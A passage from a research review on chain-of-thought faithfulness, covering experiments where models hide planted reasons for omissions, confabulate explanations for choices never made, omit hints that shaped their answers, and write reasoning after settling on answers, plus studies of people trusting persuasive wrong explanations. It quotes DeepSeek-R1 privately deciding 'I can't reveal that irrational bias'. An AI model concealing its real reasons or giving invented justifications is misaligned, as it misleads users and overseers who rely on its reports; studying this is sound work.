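| Named the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Named the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Named the reason in the control | 97.3% | 98.7% | 95.2% |

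The planted text clearly changed the lists, so the researchers knew an important part of *z*, the process behind the decision. The models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models systematically conceal what influenced them.

A model can conceal the planted reason only if it still has access to it. Chat software often deletes earlier traces before the next question, and a model without its earlier trace would have to guess why it had left Einstein out. Such guessing is unlikely to explain the results in general, because Qwen3-235B named the extreme reason 17.9% of the time, and hardly anyone would guess that a hatred of humans lay behind a list of scientists. Hao and colleagues also print two complete conversations with DeepSeek-R1 in which the earlier trace is evidently available. In one of them, the model writes in its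 new trace that it excluded Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity" and continues, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then plans a defence based on the dates of Einstein's work.

In that conversation, the model could see the real cause but gave the user a different one. However, both conversations opened with an instruction that the trace was private and visible to the user only with the model's permission. The planted text added that leaving Einstein out was "my own decision" and not the user's request. These cues invite secrecy, and a model that follows them is partly continuing a scenario the researchers set up. The second conversation is also less clear-cut. While preparing the list, the model noted in its trace that the user wouldn't see its thoughts about omitting Einstein. But when the user asked about the omission, the new trace described it as deliberately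 provocative and contained no admission that the model was hiding the real reason. Two examples can't show how often either pattern occurred in 30,000 runs.

The control is weaker evidence than its high percentages suggest. The researchers planted an uncontroversial reason for leaving out something that didn't belong, such as Newton in a list of 20th-century scientists. The results confirm that the judge can recognise a reason when a model gives one, but not that the models consult their traces, because anyone can explain Newton's absence without having seen a trace.

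Hao and colleagues also used two variants to test whether the models left out the reason because they were declining to repeat hateful text. The milder one removed the shouting and said only "I don't really like humans", and the models named that reason in 3.1% to 19.2% of cases. The other replaced hatred with a wish to deceive people, and the rates were 2.8% to 19.6%. The models therefore usually omitted the reason even when the shouting or the hatred was removed. They could also have disclosed the original reason without repeating it, since the judge gave credit for a reply that mentioned only a "highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction".

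But a well-trained chatbot is unlikely to admit readily that it wanted to deceive people. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates go together with content the model would not endorse. Qwen3-235B named the plausible reasons four times as often as the extreme ones, although it had obeyed both about equally, so its failure to name the extreme ones was probably due more to reluctance than to inability. Inability remains a good candidate for Qwen3-8B, which named even the plausible reasons only 14.2% of the time. Planting an arbitrary but harmless reason, such as that Einstein's name begins with a vowel, would help to distinguish reluctance from inability.

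DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% may also be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up only when a list lacked the item, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 runs. If they asked it every time, they also asked DeepSeek-R1 why it hadn't mentioned the item in the 43.6% of its lists that did mention it. Its rate for the remaining lists could then be as high as 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%. The same correction would raise its figure for extreme reasons to only about 7%.

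Further evidence comes from Qwen3-8B's internal activations, which were measured for how far they pointed in a direction associated with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Just before the first word of the explanation, the average was +0.25 when the model went on to withhold the extreme reason and −0.29 when it went on to disclose it. The opposite signs suggest that the two kinds of reply had diverged before the model wrote anything. However, Qwen3-8B disclosed the reason so rarely that the second average probably rests on about 50 replies, and the correlation doesn't show that sycophancy caused the model to withhold it.

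The placement of the reason also seems to affect the explanation. In a case study on American presidents, Hao and colleagues put a hateful instruction to omit Lincoln in the user's message instead of the trace. DeepSeek-R1 then explained that it had left him out "solely because you explicitly instructed me". When the same text was in its trace, it attributed the omission to an emphasis on other dimensions of importance. The model could evidently report an unpleasant influence when it could attribute that influence to someone else.

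### Explaining a choice that nobody made

Shkolnikov asked language models about a choice that never took place. The prompt gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's program wrote the "DONE" for them and later asked which option they had chosen.

At that point, every run of the same game had an identical transcript and therefore an identical internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When asked, the model spread its answers across the ten options. If it had already settled on one option, the same in every run, it should have given that option nearly all the probability. When Shkolnikov added the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" to the instructions, option 8 received about 99.9% of the probability.

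The models could therefore keep a secret when one existed. Without one, their answers changed when the question was repeated, for example from 3 to 7 to 1. Another research team had interpreted similar changes as a model changing its mind about its secret. Shkolnikov's simpler explanation is that each new question adds tokens to the conversation, so the model answers from a state that did not exist when it supposedly made the choice.

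Shkolnikov then chose an option by a random draw from the model's probabilities and left the result in the conversation. From then on, the model stuck to that option in about 99% of cases. When asked to complete a sentence that began "I chose index N because", it explained whichever option the draw had produced. If the result is 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference comes from the draw and not from any merit of either option, so a reason that sounds as if it had guided the choice is a rationalisation.

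In a comparison condition, the instructions also gave a reason for the choice, saying that the model had picked option 8 because it was even-numbered. The models gave this reason when asked. A model can thus report a real reason for a choice, at least when that reason is written in its instructions. The example is a little too easy, though, because being even is one of the first things anyone would mention about 8. Shkolnikov gives no percentages for the explanations, so it is hard to judge how much difference the supplied reason made.

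A language model with a private trace could still make a choice before announcing it, by writing its number there and looking it up later. The experiments show only that a confident account of an earlier choice is no evidence that the choice existed, which Shkolnikov calls the error of "deferred commitment".

### A word that the model came to accept

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that models don't only read the transcript and make up an explanation to suit it, though that would account for the evidence so far. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's answer with a random word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling, and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered,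 correctly, that it was an accident.

The models could have detected this from the transcript alone, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence unrelated to food. Or they could have used what they had computed before the word appeared. At every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations, which include the beginnings of a prediction about what comes next. Lindsey distinguished between the two possibilities by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

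The first step was to find a pattern that stood for bread. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

The second step was to add this pattern, multiplied by a strength *s*, to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word:

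new activation = old activation + s · v(bread).

With the concept planted in this way, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey planted concepts that didn't match the prefilled word, to check that the disturbance itself wasn't causing the change. Planting the matching concept *after* the prefilled word did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly, in case the planted pattern had overwritten it. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and smaller in many of the older Claude models.

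The transcript was the same with and without the planted concept, but Opus 4.1's verdict changed, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations as well as the words. Lindsey suggests a fairly modest mechanism, in which the model compares the word in its reply with the word it had been about to predict. Such a check would be useful in a chatbot, because people often use prefilled text to get around refusals.

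A less interesting possibility is that the planted pattern made the sentence itself seem to be about bread. Even a model that worked everything out afresh would then judge "bread" a natural reply. The copying test shows that the model could still retrieve the words of the sentence, but not that they had kept their usual associations. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a stored intention.

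Whichever is right, the check did not extend to reasons. When Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind, when the real reason was that Lindsey had planted it. In one of the two published examples, the model stated its explanation confidently. In the other, which involved the word "bread", the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it. The same reply could therefore contain a judgement that depended on the model's earlier state and an explanation that did not describe that state.

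### How well the check has held up

G. and Lindsey (2026) followed this up in *From Simulation to Enaction* with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. They gave the model vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain what was interesting about it, and sometimes prefilled the start of the answer with "Haggis is". The model had to finish the answer and then report whether anybody had prefilled the start. In the five subject areas where it detected short prefills reliably, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

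They then replaced the activations at the words of the user's request with those from a specific request, "Describe haggis". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. If the model had freely written about some other food, the same replacement could make it report a prefill that had never happened. G. and Lindsey produced such false reports in all eight areas they tried, though not always with the same timing.

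The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs one. G. and Lindsey also isolated the part of the change that carried information about surprise and found that it did not affect the verdict. This may help explain why, in Cetoli's experiment, every swap disturbed the models' predictions but few replies mentioned one.

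G. and Lindsey describe the stored activations as the model's intent. But they replaced the activations for the entire request, so the later parts of the model were in effect processing a different question. An answer about haggis is unremarkable after "Describe haggis" but a little suspicious after a request for any food, so the model could have judged the answer by comparing it with the question, without storing any plan. The experiment with "bread" is better evidence on this point, because the model could still read the original sentence despite the planted concept. The follow-up shares an author with the first study, so it isn't an independent replication.

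Other researchers have focused on a related experiment, in which Lindsey planted a concept in the model and asked it directly whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports similar detection in the open model Qwen-32B and in two larger models. Detection depends heavily on the prompt. When a document in favour of introspection was added, the accuracy of Llama-70B, one of the larger models, fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

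These replications support the claim that some models can detect a disturbance in their own activations, but they don't test whether a model can recognise its own answer. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), other critics have found that models detect that something is wrong but don't reliably identify what. The paper itself accepts that the detection is accurate and examines what it consists of. A model might represent its own state, or it might react to an irregularity and then report that there is one. In the second case, the report wouldn't explain what caused the irregularity.

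## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, so a chain of thought can have the same problem as the loan letter even though it comes before the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, called reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is fixed. They tested for this by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through the reasoning, the second half probably only justifies it.

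### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also add something to a prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of this kind by Turpin and colleagues. Their prompts contained worked multiple-choice examples, reordered so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position for the new question. When that option was wrong, the models argued for it in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

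Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, mention a hint they have used. They added one of six kinds of hint to each question, such as the user's own opinion or an answer left in the question's metadata. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

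Young repeated the measurement on twelve open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

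These rates depend on how the reasoning is classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three different methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of method. Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but they may just be leaving it out, as people do when they shorten a long deliberation to a brief reply.

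Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, passed other measures of faithfulness. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives a reason a model might not write the hint down. A model that has to convert the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal needs to write "419,430" somewhere because it will use the result later. A hint is already in the prompt, so the model can use it at every step without writing it down.

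This is a good objection to treating every omission as a fabrication. But an incomplete explanation can still mislead, as a letter about the applicant's debt would if the scanner mark had tipped the decision. The hint test can't show whether the stated reasons also contributed to the answer, which is what matters. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in less than 2%. Some of the unacknowledged hints may have contributed little, because a model that can solve a puzzle has less need of a hint that agrees with its solution.

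### Forecasting an event the model remembers

A model's memory can act as a hint too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events and told them to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. The others happened later. The researchers used the Brier score,

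B = (p − y)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

From their reasoning, the models appeared to have obeyed the cut-off date. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the chains of thought didn't mention anything after that date. Yet these models scored 0.097 better on events they could remember than on those they couldn't. The gap was smaller for ordinary models, at 0.067, although slightly more of their reasoning mentioned later events.

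Li and colleagues tested whether the remembered events were just easier to predict by giving two models the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on events that neither could remember. This is only one pair of models, but the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. Anyone who read DeepSeek's reasoning would have thought it had inferred the forecast from older information.

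### A question and its reverse

The same thing can happen with no hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model reasoned that the river is in India, that the salt flat is in Argentina, and that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern, and it correctly answered no. When asked separately whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second.

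The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other subjects, and asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

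The river example meets the first condition, with 99% correct one way round and 37% the other.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the questions that passed their filters are ambiguous, so ambiguity could account for all the unfaithful pairs of the best models, though not for a rate of 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs when given a larger reasoning budget, because it made up reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

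Differences in recall, rather than post-hoc rationalisation, could explain many of the pairs. If a change of wording makes a model recall a different release date for a film, that date may produce the answer, and the reasoning would be wrong but faithful. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts. In another 18%, the model used the same facts both times but changed the argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

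Arcuschin and colleagues found that they could partly read the model's leaning towards yes or no from its activations before the reasoning began. This is better evidence of rationalisation than the inconsistent facts, which they think also point to it because the model gets them right for one question and wrong for its reverse. Their conditions select pairs in which one answer is usually right and the other usually wrong, so the facts would tend to follow that pattern even without rationalisation.

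### Reading the answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read the answer at that point with a probe, a simple calculation that predicts something about a model from its activations. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima; whether an action is socially acceptable; whether a statement about sport is plausible; and whether a conclusion follows from the given order of three books on a shelf.

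Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They then let the model write its reasoning and its answer. For 500 training questions, they averaged the recorded activations separately for each final answer and subtracted one average from the other:

w = average of x (final answer yes) − average of x (final answer no).

This difference of means is a direction in the space of activations, pointing from "no" towards "yes". For each of 500 new questions, the probe measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed the same way:

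s = cos(x, w).

A high *s* predicts "yes". The researchers randomised whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

They scored the probe by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher *s* than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The accuracies below are averages over the five models, and the AUC column gives the lowest and highest values.

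| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social judgements | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the reasoning hardly changed the models' accuracy, and the probe could predict nearly every answer before the models had written any reasoning. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models worked out the answer while writing.

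This pattern does not always hold. Reasoning improved accuracy almost as much on sport as on logic, yet the sport answers were much easier to predict. This is possible because reasoning can raise accuracy by nine points while leaving most answers unchanged. Gemma 2 9B made the largest gain, from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but it also had the most predictable answers of the five models on that task.

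A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. A sentence that mentions an iPhone is quite likely to contain an anachronism, for example, and a probe could pick up on the iPhone before the model had drawn any conclusion from it. Cox and colleagues therefore also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The models didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers on the anachronism task, but when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of those answers changed, depending on the model.

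Probes can also detect an answer that comes from a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow a hint and justify its answer without mentioning the hint. A probe applied to the activations before the reasoning began did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than both.

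### Pushing the model towards the other answer

If the direction *w* represents the answer, pushing the activations along it should change the model's answer. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every token it wrote, much as Lindsey had added the pattern for bread. A positive multiple pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

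Any large disturbance can confuse a model, and if it then guesses on a yes-or-no question, it will change its answer half the time. So the researchers also pushed by the same amount in random directions at right angles to *w* for comparison. Pushing along *w* flipped more answers in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes disturbed less.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then judged the reasoning behind the flipped answers by whether its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Two kinds of failure are especially interesting:

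- *Confabulation* is a false premise that supports the new answer. In a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the undisturbed model began from a true premise and correctly judged a sentence implausible. After a push towards "yes", it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible.
- *Non-entailment* is a set of true premises followed by a conclusion they don't support. One question stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether it was plausible that they were the cheapest. After a push towards "no", the model repeated that limes were the cheapest and concluded that the statement was implausible.

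In a sample of 200 judgements of flipped answers, 108 responses showed both confabulation and non-entailment, 47 showed only confabulation, and 40 showed only non-entailment. Responses with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, which suggests that strong pushes also damaged the models' ability to reason.

Cox and colleagues use each pattern to answer an objection to their interpretation. The invented premises fit the new answer too well for the push to have simply broken the model's reasoning. The model also reached conclusions that its own premises contradicted, which would not have happened if the push had changed the answer only by changing the reasoning.

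But the two patterns occur in different responses, so they could have different causes. In the Messi example, the model may have drawn its conclusion from the false premise it had just written, in which case the reasoning did produce the answer. In the limes example, the push could have acted directly on the final words, because the researchers kept applying it while the model wrote its answer. They acknowledge this second possibility and say that future experiments could stop the push before the final answer. The experiment shows fairly clearly that a direction available before the reasoning can influence the answer, but less clearly that the models had committed to an answer and then written reasoning to support it.

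The five models were also small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and every question had only two possible answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe was considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms. Pushing along *w* flipped hardly any more answers than pushing in a random direction, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was still above 0.9. In that model, the early answer that the probe could read did not seem to control the final one. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may decide more of their answers while writing out their reasoning.

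### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model that writes one token at a time can still aim for a particular ending. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from poetry. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead.

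The researchers found these plans by circuit tracing, a method that identifies patterns of activation that represent particular concepts and follows how one leads to another. They then used it to compare what the model wrote about a calculation with what it had computed. The model's reasoning was faithful on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, because the trace included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it.

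In a third version of the problem, described by Barez and colleagues, the prompt asked for a result that depended on a cosine and suggested that the answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it could reach 4 only if the cosine was 0.8. It wrote down 0.8 as the cosine and then multiplied it to get 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to get 0.8, although its written solution presented 4 as the result of the calculation. Zelikman and colleagues deliberately had GPT-J reason towards marked answers to make training data, whereas this prompt asked for a solution to the problem.

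The hint experiments showed that a hint had changed the answer, and this circuit trace shows how the hint entered the argument. However, tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took the researchers several hours, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. A visible path from the hint to the intermediate step is therefore stronger evidence than the failure to find a cosine calculation, which might have been in the part they couldn't see.

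### Why difficulty matters

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that a language model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps the model can take without writing anything down. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers found both steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, its answer changed to Sacramento.

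A model can carry out two steps within its layers, but some problems need more steps as they get larger. One example is working out whether two points in a network are connected, which no fixed number of layers can do once the network is large enough. Writing gets around this limit because the model reads each intermediate result back in at the first layer and can start the next step from there. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues find that written reasoning helps most with mathematics and symbolic logic, and often makes almost no difference to questions of knowledge or common sense.

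So on an easy question, the model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning then does little more than defend that answer. On a question with many steps, the model has to work through some of them before it has an answer, unless it guesses, remembers the answer or finds a hint. A model with more layers can do more steps without writing them down, so more questions are easy for it. The cosine problem differs because it was too hard for Claude 3.5 Haiku even with written reasoning, and the suggested answer gave the model something to work towards.

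Experiments on larger models broadly support this account. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could detect the final answer in the activations long before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, they found much more real reasoning. Stopping the models once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, at similar accuracy. Models backtracked or reported a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's answer, which suggests that these remarks reflected real reasoning.

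*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used the older method of stopping the model after each step and asking for the answer. By this measure, the answer was available early in fewer than 5% of cases and built up gradually over the steps. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the model had not already settled on the answer.

Even when a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, it may keep reasoning long after the answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three recent open models on mathematics, logic and science. They kept only the chains of thought that had clearly raised the model's confidence in its answer. When they cut these off after each sentence, they found that confidence usually jumped at a single point. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached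 its final answer after 13% to 23% of the text, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43% to 68%.

To test whether the remaining text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the jump | Answer kept, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems a little too strong, since changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. The later text also contains a good deal of double-checking, which leaves the answer unchanged when it finds no mistake but might have changed it if there had been one.

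They also disagree with Boppana and colleagues about difficulty. In their own data, the point at which the answer settled depended more on the model family than on the task. The two findings are compatible if difficulty determines how much work a model has to do and training determines how long it keeps writing afterwards.

### Good arguments for settled answers

Reasoning can accurately describe how a model reached its answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the written text. Suppose a model solves 3x + 7 = 22 within its layers and then writes out the steps it took. Deleting the text wouldn't change the answer, but the explanation is still faithful. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an earlier account of the experiments by Cox and colleagues, repeats this argument from the blogger nostalgebraist. An answer can also depend on the written text while the text misdescribes how it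 does so. Lanham and colleagues likewise warned that reasoning which isn't post-hoc may still be unfaithful.

The two properties do seem to occur separately in practice. In the experiments in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak. A model that has learned the answer may also have learned good reasons for it, which would make it less likely to make them up.

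Cox and colleagues add that defending an early answer can be sensible. A model that is confident in a correct answer gains little by working it out again, and it is right to ignore a mistake in its reasoning that points to a different answer. When the early answer is wrong, the same habit leads the model to invent premises that support it.

A correct answer can also come with a bad argument. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and looked for invalid steps in solutions that reached the right answer. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that *n* = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints"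 ruled out every *n* above 1.

No such examination had taken place. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step to be obviously invalid, so it could recognise the gap. A grader who checked only the final answer to the Putnam problem would have marked it correct. Such shortcuts often recurred. When the researchers had models solve the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% in general.

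## How people respond to convincing reasons for wrong answers

Several experiments show that people often accept wrong answers that come with convincing reasons. A grader with an answer key can reject such answers, but people who ask an AI for help usually have no key, and the explanation may be the only thing they can check. It is harder to tell how much of the effect is due to the reasons and how much to the answer itself.

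### Trust in right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate explanations of answers to multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each person saw 40 questions, and the answer attributed to the AI was wrong in 30 of them. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the explanations, for both right and wrong answers. The researchers gave it each answer in the prompt and instructed it to persuade the reader and not to check the answer. They then used smaller models to screen the explanations and removed the least convincing.

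Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for each rating from a short list.

| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Their view of AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant (p = .253). Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the explanation cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Similarly, the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study could not tell from a surrogate that the bail model used race.

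But the first row leaves out about a third of the ratings. Over all of them, trust was significantly higher for right answers, by 0.37 points, so the participants as a whole did notice some difference. The row for each rating also depended on what participants said had influenced them. Somebody who knows that an answer is wrong may well credit their own knowledge, which puts their low rating in the second row instead of the first. People can also be wrong about what influenced them, like the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this sorting.

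The comparison isolates the effect of a right or wrong answer fairly well, because the same model wrote both kinds of explanation under the same instructions. But it can't show what the explanations added, since no group saw a wrong answer without one. Such a group might also have given an average rating of about 4.5, which is only slightly above the middle of the scale. The survey also asked how much people trusted the explanation, not the answer, and nobody had to act on either.

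Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without explanations in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

In the exam study, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers also varied widely with difficulty and subject. On easy questions, mean trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers more on average (4.73 against 4.53). They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in politics and history (3.71 against 5.00). Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the AI when they can't check it. That could explain why the gap disappears, but not why it reverses. Perhaps the right answer to a hard exam question is often the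 less obvious one, which would make a wrong answer easier to argue for.

People aged 18 to 24 trusted right answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones, while the gap was about half a point or more in every older group.

People tended to trust explanations that read like sober expert advice, with a neutral tone and references to evidence, more than flattering or emotional ones. But Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources. These findings may differ because readers who can open a source have a chance to find the mistake, whereas a citation that a model adds to sound credible makes the text more impressive.

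### False verdicts on news headlines

The IMDb study could not separate the effect of a false label from the effect of its highlights. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) could separate the effect of an AI's verdict on a news headline from the effect of its explanation. The study's 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after seeing the AI's verdict. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a reason for it. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", so the researchers had a reason for each verdict on every headline.

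| Headline and verdict | Change in belief from the verdict alone | Further change from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI calls it true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headline, AI calls it false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

All four effects are statistically significant. If they add up, the explanation accounted for about 30% of the total shift in each row and the verdict alone accounted for the rest. By analogy, many readers of the film reviews may have accepted the flipped labels mainly because they came from the AI.

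Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not registered this comparison in advance, and it may favour the deceptive explanations, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

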